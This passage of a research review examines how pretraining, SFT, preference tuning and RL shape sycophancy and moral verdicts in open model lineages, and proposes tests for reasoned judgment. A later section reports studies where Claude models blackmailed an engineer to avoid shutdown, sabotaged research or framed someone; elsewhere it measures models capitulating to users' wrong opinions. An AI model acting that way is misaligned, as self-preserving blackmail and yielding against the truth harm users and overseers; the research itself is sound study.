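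Post-training then raised or lowered the amount, with a median change of 0.11 between the base and the released model. Capitulation fell on the Instruct route of Olmo 3 7B and rose on the Think route, but deference was similar in the two released models (0.37 and 0.41). By the identity, the difference in capitulation must come mostly from commitment. The Instruct model was slightly less likely to answer "wrong" when "wrong" was the planted verdict and the user just asked again, while the Think model tended to keep the verdict it had apparently given. Measuring capitulation alone would make the Instruct model look more resistant to users' opinions than it was.

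Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about base models. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched from the correct answer to the suggested wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B switched on 11 questions as a base model and on about 5,950 as an assistant. Three of the other four model families showed a similar contrast. In OLMo 2 7B, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

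The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched more often than its assistant. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

The type of question and the model family probably explain much of the conflict. On Huang and Cai's second set of 240 factual claims, the Llama 3.1 8B base hardly capitulated either (0.06), while the three assistants built on it reached 0.12 to 0.25. The Olmo 3 7B base reached 0.39 on the same claims. Only one of the seven cues that Gupta and colleagues used was an opinion from the user. Others were irrelevant facts or wrongly answered examples, which a model can follow without deferring to anybody.

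Yielding isn't always bad, since a user can be right. But on the factual claims, Olmo 3 7B Instruct deferred to the user about as much when the planted answer was incorrect (0.38) as when it was correct (0.42). The moral accounts have not been analyzed in the same way.

The model's own verdict on an account had more weight in larger models. Huang and Cai estimated how much the second verdict depended on the user's opinion, the planted verdict, and the verdict the model gave when it saw the account alone. In Olmo 3 7B, the user's opinion had the largest weight at every checkpoint. In the two released 32B models, the model's own verdict had weights of 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.48 and 0.51 for the user's opinion. These weights are only roughly comparable, because one input is graded and the other has just two values. Larger models' judgments may therefore be less susceptible to the user's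 influence, although the user's unsupported opinion still had considerable weight in the 32B models.

### Which questions a model yields on

Two checkpoints can yield to pressure equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts where the released model yields, using their item maps, which contain one pressure effect for each of the 240 accounts.

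A simple correlation would be misleading, since two checkpoints could agree merely because the same shaky verdicts collapse in both without any pressure. They therefore first predicted the final map from 16 numbers per account that describe the source checkpoint's verdicts without pressure. They then added the checkpoint's own map and measured the improvement on accounts left out of the fit:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the map}}{\text{error without the map}}$$

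Both errors are sums of squares. If adding the map reduces the error from 100 to 15, $I$ is 0.85. The table gives $I$ for the effect of a stated opinion.

| Released model | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Best sibling route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
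| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The base model's map is almost no help in predicting where the released model will yield, even when the base already yields a lot. Most of the map forms in post-training, but the stage varies. On the Think routes, it was nearly complete after SFT. On the Instruct routes and in Tülu 3 8B, a large part of it formed during DPO. The high values for DPO checkpoints mainly show that reinforcement learning, the only stage left before release, changed the map little.

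Models built on the same base can differ widely in capitulation. For an account of headbutting a teacher over a paper, capitulation was 0.80 in one model built on Olmo 3 7B and 0.18 in another, though the researchers picked this account because the difference was so large.

For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which pressure had the largest effect. A list made from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list made from a sibling and 20% expected from random selection.

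Several models are exceptions. For the RL-Zero models, which have no SFT or DPO stage, the base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of a combined map covering all the forms of pressure. OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its map during reinforcement learning. In SmolLM3, K2-Horizon and Apertus 1.5, most of the map appeared only in the last stage. Unlike the other lineages, K2-Horizon also had a fairly stable map in mid-training, but post-training replaced it.

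Some maps are also unreliable. The map for the released Apertus 1 8B barely reproduced when the two answer options swapped places (reliability 0.09). Narrating the exchanges changed the maps, but the DPO checkpoint remained the best predictor.

### Three benchmarks, three pipelines

Yang and colleagues tested the older view more directly by scoring every major training stage of three open models on three existing benchmarks. SycEval counts how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a series of rebuttals. The questions from Perez and colleagues measure agreement with a user's opinions. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation, vague guidance and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in replies to people who want advice.

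The entries are percentages after SFT, after preference tuning, and at release.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4, 48.0, 42.6 | 60.5, 63.8, 67.9 | 50.9, 45.1, 45.7 |
| Perez | 91.8, 91.8, 91.7 | 79.6, 81.8, 93.5 | 84.8, 92.0, 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6, 74.2, 74.5 | 83.9, 87.9, 86.8 | 74.5, 73.7, 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference tuning raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

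The 92% figure somewhat understates how much preference tuning adds to agreement with the user. The Perez questions offer two options, so a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. The SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 had 83% of the preference-tuned model's agreement above that baseline, and the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 had 68% of the released model's. Most of the gap between the two Olmo 3 models came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which added 11.7 points even though one wouldn't expect it to teach agreement with political opinions.

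The result also depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. On SycEval, all three models were less sycophantic after SFT than at the base checkpoint. But SmolLM3's sycophancy score had fallen to 24.5% after mid-training, and SFT then more than doubled it. Without the mid-training checkpoint, SFT would appear to have reduced SmolLM3's sycophancy.

Preference tuning raised sycophancy on all three benchmarks in Olmo 3, on one in Tülu 3 and on none in SmolLM3. Averaging over the models hides this difference, which suggests examining how Olmo 3's preference data differed from the other models'.

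### How DPO made Olmo 3 yield more

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, then challenged their correct answers in 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate hardly changed during reinforcement learning.

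In about half of the pairs in that DPO stage, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gave in to the same challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

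They then trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the resulting models. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so some of this relationship may reflect the difference in ability between teachers. Still, the label reversal is an intervention on the training data, which most evidence in this field lacks.

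Hardly any of the preference pairs showed a model giving in to a user, and only 4% were conversations with more than one turn. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, in 5.9% and 6.4% of cases. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Although the data favored correcting the user, the model still became more likely to give in under pressure. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made no difference, so whatever caused the tendency was spread thinly across the data.

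Sycophancy increased after DPO in this case, although a researcher who inspected the preference labels would have predicted a decrease. The case therefore distinguishes yielding to the current user from matching what the labels rewarded. The result also undermines one argument by Yang and colleagues, which rests on models seeing 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference tuning, with a similar average activation of a sycophancy direction in both. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so the number of examples is a poor measure of its effect. When Blank and colleagues ran SFT on only the preferred answers, sycophancy increased by less than half as much as under DPO.

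Tülu 3 had no such large increase. Its official DPO stage, which used answers from a varied pool of models, slightly lowered the rate, but replacing those answers with pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. The problem therefore seems to come from a particular way of building preference pairs, and it also occurred with six related training methods.

Olmo 3's SycEval score rose by only 3.3 points over the same stage, which remains puzzling. SycEval's rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations, and the SFT model already abandoned its answer 60.5% of the time. That may have left less room for an increase than the milder challenges used by Blank and colleagues did.

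Their test has no neutral remark for comparison, however. Huang and Cai found that from DPO onward, the Instruct model tended to reverse a planted moral verdict just because the user asked for an answer again. The same tendency could explain some of the rise from 12% to 32%. Adding a neutral second turn to the 1,000 questions would show how much of the rise is a response to pressure.

### What raters rewarded

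To say that a model drifted toward what raters rewarded, one needs to know whether they rewarded agreement, and in which cases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a reward changes a model. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees. With $\beta$ as in the DPO loss, the ideal result of RLHF changes that probability by

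$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the answers that agree, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger. If training is gentle, it is enough to compare the two average rewards.

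Suppose agreeing answers earn 0.5 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that agreed 40% of the time would end up agreeing 64% of the time, but one that agreed 2% of the time would reach only 5%. The same bias in the reward increases agreement much more where the model was undecided, as it is on many moral questions. This is also one reason a single reward could make two models yield on different questions.

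Preference data vary a lot. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
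|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF records the choices of crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment used annotators in five countries and aimed to capture diverse values.

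The table helps explain the result from Sharma and colleagues. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but the preference was much stronger for valid claims than for invalid moral ones, where it nearly disappeared. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, but as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a model might still learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not the user is right.

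The Chatbot Arena figure is the most worrying for moral judgment. People who made an invalid moral claim, presumably often about their own conduct, clearly preferred answers that agreed with it. A lineage tuned on such votes would be a good place to look for drift toward rater approval. The HH-RLHF and Community Alignment figures give much less reason to expect this drift, so what raters reward has to be measured separately for each dataset.

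The older view holds only in a narrower form. Preference tuning isn't necessary for sycophancy, because most of the lineages yielded before that stage and SFT accounts for much of the rest. But it can make sycophancy considerably worse, as the label reversal in Olmo 3 shows, and it often determines which questions a model yields on. Raters' preference for agreement is one possible cause, but it can't explain the result in Olmo 3, where the labels favoured correction.

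### Common opinion

None of these studies measured drift toward common opinion across checkpoints. ELEPHANT comes closest. Some of its items are posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. A model counts as sycophantic if it clears a writer whom the readers condemned. Because the readers' verdict is treated as the right answer, a model that copied it every time would get a perfect score on these items, so they can't detect excessive reliance on common opinion.

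A related ELEPHANT test avoids this problem. It takes a post whose writer the readers cleared of blame, retells it from the other party's side, and checks whether the model clears both people. Clearing both is inconsistent, whatever the readers thought. But the test measures whether the model sides with whoever is speaking, which again concerns the present user. Yang and colleagues report average ELEPHANT scores that include neither kind of verdict, only how validating, indirect or accepting the written replies were.

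A test would ask a representative sample of people about each account, then compare the share who answer "wrong" with the model's log-odds at every checkpoint, with no user opinion in the prompt. The fit would probably improve early in pretraining, because knowing what people think helps predict what they write. It would also improve if people and the model were both getting the answers right, so the most informative accounts are those on which two populations disagree, such as respondents in different countries. If the model's verdicts moved toward one population during preference tuning, and the raters came from that population, the raters would be a likely cause. The same movement during pretraining would more likely come from the text.

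## Testing for reasoned consolidation

Growing agreement between a model and the people it is compared with is weak evidence of consolidation, because a model could match every survey respondent, or even be right every time, without having a good reason for any of its verdicts. Kilov and colleagues compare this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and could do so without understanding division.

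### Why matching verdicts is not enough

Most research on moral competence has nevertheless relied on matching. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference such as crowdworkers' answers. In 33 papers the researchers asked models for justifications, but none tested whether the verdicts were actually based on those justifications.

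Their main objection to reference answers is that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so someone has to combine the different answers into one. The combined answers can be inconsistent even if each respondent's answers are consistent.

| | Did this lie do harm? | Are harmful lies wrong? | Was this lie wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
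| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that copied the majority answer to each question would judge that the lie did harm, that harmful lies are wrong, and that this lie was not wrong.

Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a model is reasonable. It should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, be able to give adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. Someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, but that is much easier than choosing a single right answer for every case.

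The measures in the table turn the demands for reasons and consistency into tests that a researcher can repeat along a lineage.

| Measure | Rise that would count | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between principles and verdicts | The principles a checkpoint accepts most strongly make the most difference to its verdicts | It became better at applying rules of any kind |
| Stability under reordering | Fewer verdicts flip when the options swap places, and the user's framing has no more influence than before | Verdicts became firmer without becoming better |
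| Reasons versus insistence | A relevant fact changes the verdict more, and a bare opinion changes it no more than before | The fact also revealed what the user wanted to hear |
| Transfer to unlike cases | Training on one kind of case improves verdicts on a very different kind | The model answers "wrong" more often everywhere |
| Dependence on stated reasons | Removing a fact the model cited changes the verdict more than removing another fact | The model cites whatever is most conspicuous |

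### Agreement between principles and verdicts

To test a principle $p$, such as "it is wrong to knowingly expose someone to a serious allergen", a researcher first measures how strongly the checkpoint accepts it. The checkpoint then judges two matched cases, one that breaks the principle and one that doesn't. For this principle, they could be the peanut and chocolate-chip versions of the cookie story. The difference between the log-odds of "wrong" is

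$$D_c(p) = J_c(s_{\text{breaks}}) - J_c(s_{\text{keeps}})$$

Agreement is the correlation between $D_c(p)$ and the checkpoint's acceptance of $p$ across a hundred or so principles. Judging everything to be wrong does not raise a checkpoint's agreement, because its differences are then close to zero. The set needs some principles that the checkpoint rejects or barely accepts, since the correlation means little if the checkpoint accepts every principle equally.

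A parallel test with non-moral rules, such as a library's lending rules, would show whether the improvement is specific to morality. Where the training data is open, researchers also need to search it for passages that state a principle next to similar examples, because a model could learn both together without connecting them.

Agreement shouldn't require the model to follow one moral theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about cases in four steps, and another model scored how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. The dominant theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. Answers that kept to one theory were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched at every step. In a separate experiment, restricting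 step-by-step reasoning to a single theory lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%.

Answers that switched between moral theories were somewhat easier to overturn by persuasion, so switching isn't always harmless. But an answer that mentions a promise in one step and the consequences in the next may be the result of weighing both. A measure that counted this as incoherence would penalise good moral reasoning.

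### Stability under reordering

The log-odds in the two orders are $m + b$ and $m - b$, where the verdict $m$ is their average and the position effect $b$ is half their difference. The model's answer flips between orders when $b$ is larger than $m$ in absolute value, so training can prevent a flip by shrinking the position effect or by making the verdict firmer.

Suppose $m$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.6. The log-odds of "wrong" are 1.0 in one order and −0.2 in the other, so the verdict flips. If training doubles $m$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, the log-odds become 1.4 and 0.2, and the model answers "wrong" in both orders. If "wrong" was a mistake, the model now makes it consistently. Flip rates should therefore be reported with the separate changes in $m$ and $b$.

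### Training a model on its own moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) asked whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its verdicts. They found that a model's judgments can become much more stable without getting any better.

Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, was trained on dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted the dilemmas and expressed the two conflicting duties in each as logical formulas. A solver program then checked that each duty could be fulfilled alone but no action could fulfill both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

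The small model argued every dilemma from five assigned ethical theories, writing eight answers for each. It then judged which answer was better argued in each of the 28 possible pairs, comparing every pair in both orders. A preference that flipped with the order counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning made the winning answers more likely. The reward in this training did not depend on human raters or an answer key.

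The judge performed reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it chose the same argument in both presentation orders about two-thirds of the time, and when it did, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time.

Training made "must" and "should" much more common and "because" less common, and it lengthened the average answer from 780 to 1,078 words. The reward favoured words of obligation more strongly than any other stylistic feature measured. The same shift appeared under all five ethical theories, so the model had learned a confident style rather than a particular moral view.

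De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then used three benchmarks. Each MoralChoice scenario has two possible actions, and the flip rate comes from the 680 ambiguous scenarios. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options. ELEPHANT is the collection of advice posts that Yang and colleagues also used.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places (MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
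| Advice is indirect (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer verdicts and hedged less, but it also accepted the user's framing more often. It sided with the narrator about as much as before.

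The framing result depends on the model scoring its own replies. Scoring by a larger Gemma model also showed an increase, of 4.3 percentage points, but flagged the problem in 54% of the original replies rather than 5%. The fable scores don't depend on a judge, but they fell only slightly, and finding a fable's moral partly tests reading comprehension. It is safer to conclude that moral judgment did not improve than that it got worse.

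The added stability was also limited to verdicts. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, swapping their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Two other training runs showed a similar gain in stability. One used synthetic dilemmas, and the other also trained the hidden thinking before each answer, which the main run did not. Their rates of siding with the narrator were 4.6 and 3.7 points higher, respectively, than the main run's. All the runs used the same small model, and each setup ran only once.

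Putting four worked examples in the prompt made the original model even more stable without any training. Carefully chosen examples reduced flips to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Even randomly chosen examples reduced flips to 4.3%, although siding with the narrator rose slightly and acceptance of the user's framing reached 81.4%. If four randomly chosen examples can improve stability this much, greater stability at a later checkpoint is weak evidence that the model's judgments became more reasoned.

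De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most convenient premise, which is the one the user supplied. They haven't tested this directly, but an open lineage would allow a test. If they are right, decisiveness and acceptance of the user's framing should rise together from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Using consistency to find judgments in base models

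Coherence is more useful for finding out what a base model has already learned. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied a method called Internal Coherence Maximization to four base models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. It takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "it's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

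$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled claims}) - I$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$, $P$ is the base model's probability for that label, $I$ is the number of logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label well from the others. The search uses no human labels. It starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises others, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally accepting one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck.

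The resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time in every model on 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments. When asked directly, the Llama 3.1 8B base model did only slightly better than chance, and the assistant version was about 8 percentage points more accurate.

On the ETHICS dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on everyday moral cases rose from 65% with direct questions to 86% with the coherent labels. It rose from about 58% to 80% on questions about duty and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on the utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but those questions only require choosing the more pleasant of two experiences, so they don't test that ability very well.

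These results suggest that much of the moral improvement after post-training could come from making existing judgments easier to elicit. A checkpoint study could test this by running the coherence search alongside direct questions at each checkpoint. If the search were 85% accurate on both the base model and the SFT checkpoint, while accuracy on direct questions rose from 55% to 80%, SFT would mostly have changed how readily the model expressed its judgments. If accuracy rose on both measures, that would be better evidence that the judgments themselves had changed.

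The labels in these tests are people's opinions. Norm Bank is explicitly a record of what its participants thought, so a base model could find the labels by predicting common opinion. Norm Bank also includes material from ETHICS, and either dataset may have been in the pretraining text. Mistral 7B's 96% on everyday moral cases is high enough to make it worth checking whether they were. The results show that the base models contain a lot of information about accepted moral judgments, but not that the models have reasons for those judgments.

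### Reasons versus insistence

Capitulation measures only how the model responds to insistence. To test how it responds to reasons as well, each item also needs a fact that weakens the case for the first verdict. In the peanut story, that fact could be that the friend's doctor had confirmed, in front of the narrator, that the allergy was gone.

Let $J_n$ be the log-odds of "wrong" after a neutral remark, $J_r$ the log-odds after the relevant fact, and $J_o$ the log-odds after the bare opinion that the act was fine. The effects of the reason and of insistence are

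$$R = J_n - J_r, \qquad B = J_n - J_o$$

The table gives the probability of "wrong" for two invented checkpoints.

| | Neutral remark | Relevant fact | Bare opinion | $R$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 3.04 | 0.46 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

Checkpoint 2 responds more strongly to the fact, so it would look more reasonable if judged by $R$ alone. But the bare opinion has exactly the same effect, so the fact may have influenced the checkpoint only by showing what the user wanted to hear. Under reasoned consolidation, $R$ should rise while $B$ falls or stays level.

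Putting the new fact in the story, before the user has expressed any view, removes most of this ambiguity. Another control is to give an irrelevant reason, such as "it was fine, because the cookies took two hours to bake". If this has nearly as much effect as the medical fact, the model is responding to the form of a reason and not its content. A third is to give a fact that counts against the user's opinion, such as "it was fine, she only spent one night in hospital". A model that follows reasons should judge the act more harshly after this, even though the user is asking for leniency.

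The relevant fact shouldn't always be obvious in the test items. Kilov and colleagues first used published moral scenarios, and assessors rated four of six models above members of the public at identifying the morally relevant features. They then wrote new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and three of the six models did worse than the public. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't describe current ones, but a checkpoint study could easily have the same problem. Some items should therefore mention the doctor's news in passing, among details about the kitchen and the weather.

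Assessors in the second experiment didn't rate professional philosophers' answers above the public's either. The philosophers may have reasoned no better about these cases, or the assessors may have been unable to recognize better reasoning. If the assessors couldn't recognize it, ratings of how well a model reasons are a poor substitute for testing what changes its verdict.

### Transfer to unlike cases

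If the training data is open, a researcher can sort test cases by how closely they resemble the examples from a training stage, then compare how much the model improves on close and distant cases. A cleaner method is to fine-tune a copy of every checkpoint on the same small set of cases, perhaps about hidden allergens, and test each copy on cases such as lending a friend a car with failing brakes. Half of the test cases should describe acceptable acts, so that simply answering "wrong" more often doesn't raise a model's score.

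The best evidence that reasons help with transfer concerns models' conduct rather than their verdicts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some of Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in the other two it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests.

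| Additional training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, all showing good conduct | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | About 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting step | 19% |

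The model behaved well in every example of the first two datasets. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions about values such as honesty and transparency while generating the data, then removed the instructions before training.

The advice data was much less like the tests. Its users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asked Claude what to do, whereas in the tests the model faced the dilemma itself and could act using tools. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Most of the effect came from the rewriting.

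The advantage of the advice data was even clearer in separate audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

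Another experiment used general documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Together they reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

One would expect this pattern if reasons carry over better than examples of good conduct alone. But the rewriting probably changed more than the reasons. It may also have made the answers more thorough or improved the actions they recommended. A cleaner test would keep the recommendations the same and replace the reasons with irrelevant text of equal length.

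The model may also have learned a character more than a set of reasons. A good reason not to blackmail someone applies whatever the AI is called, but before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought.

Writing for another Anthropic team seven months later, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, saying that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data transfers much better than other data, but did not show that transfer is reliable, and they warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

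*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, by trying to improve benchmark scores. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these tests seem to measure the same problem in a new setting, which requires less generalization than going from giving advice to refusing to blackmail someone.

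Rewarding moral reasoning can improve a model's score on one moral test and lower it on another. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) trained Gemma-2-27B on a repeated cooperation game while another model scored its moral reasoning. Gemma's choices in 30 unrelated scenarios then became slightly more ethical, with the average score falling from 0.048 to 0.032 on a scale where lower is better. But its accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. Its answers were still readable, so the drop in accuracy came from changed verdicts.

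Rewarding moral actions instead of moral reasoning gave the same 66.5%, so the reasoning reward wasn't uniquely harmful. Singh also suspects that very small models learn moral language from such rewards without changing their behaviour. A study of transfer therefore needs several tests far from the training tasks, some of verdicts and some of behaviour.

### Dependence on stated reasons

A model may give an excellent reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. To test for this, a researcher can ask for a verdict and the facts that support it, then remove one of those facts from the story and ask again. Removing a fact the model didn't mention provides the comparison:

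$$C = \overline{\lvert J(s) - J(s_{-\text{cited}})\rvert} - \overline{\lvert J(s) - J(s_{-\text{other}})\rvert}$$

The bars are averages over stories, $s_{-\text{cited}}$ is the story without the cited fact, and $s_{-\text{other}}$ is the story without the other fact. If the model's stated reason is that the narrator knew about the allergy, removing that fact should change the verdict much more than removing the friend's job.

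However, $C$ could be high just because the model cites the most obvious fact, as almost anyone would. A stricter comparison removes facts that people often cite for that story but this checkpoint didn't. If those facts affect its verdict as much as the ones it cited do, its stated reasons reveal little about how it judged the story.

Another approach is to write the reasons into the assistant's turn, change one, and see whether the verdict changes to match. This test is easier to run, but its results are harder to interpret because language models learn to continue text consistently. Even a base model may produce the verdict that fits whatever argument comes before it.

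Post-training can change how a model's reasons relate to its verdicts without a verdict benchmark detecting it. In the main run by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the overlap in wording between the model's hidden thinking and its visible answer fell by 35%. They warn that this kind of training could separate the stated justification from the verdict. Shared wording is only a rough indicator of that separation, and removing facts would test for it more directly.

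Snoswell and colleagues add that a justification is valuable only if the model would give the same consideration equal weight in similar cases. A checkpoint's own explanations could therefore serve as the principles in the first measure. If a checkpoint condemns the peanut cookies and explains that the narrator knew about the danger, it should also condemn someone who knowingly serves shellfish to an allergic guest, and should judge a host who didn't know about the allergy less harshly. This test only works once a checkpoint can write clear explanations.

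## Deciding between the two explanations

No single measure decides between consolidation and drift. Verdicts that stop flipping when the options swap places, for example, could be a sign of either. To judge a lineage, a researcher has to ask how probable each pattern in its training history would be under each explanation:

$$\frac{P(\text{drift}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{consolidation}\mid\text{pattern})} = \frac{P(\text{drift})}{P(\text{consolidation})}\times\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{drift})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{consolidation})}$$

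Suppose verdicts would jump at SFT in 60% of lineages that drifted and in 60% of lineages that consolidated. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the jump favors neither explanation. If stability would grow in 80% of drifting lineages and 70% of consolidating ones, the ratio is 1.14, which is nearly as uninformative. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but even rough guesses help to avoid giving every pattern equal weight. Multiplying the ratios of several patterns assumes that they are independent. Deference and capitulation come largely from the same answers, so using both would count much of the evidence twice.

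| Pattern across checkpoints | What it favours | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict forms in pretraining and stays the same | Neither, though preference tuning can't be its source | The pretraining text contained the test items and their labels |
| Verdicts jump at SFT | Neither, until one knows who or what wrote the SFT answers | The model learned the answer format, or stopped giving everything the same label |
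| Preference tuning changes verdicts item by item while the average stays level | Drift, if the verdicts moved toward answers that won comparisons | Chance differences between runs, or order effects that vary by item |
| Coherence and yielding both rise | Drift | The model was unsure and treated the user's opinion as evidence |
| Coherence and response to relevant facts rise, but yielding does not | Consolidation | The facts also revealed what the user wanted to hear |
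| Sibling routes converge on the same verdicts | Consolidation, if their data and raters differed | The routes share an SFT checkpoint or a teacher model |
| Sibling routes diverge | Drift, if each moved toward what its own raters preferred | New seeds on one route produce as much divergence |

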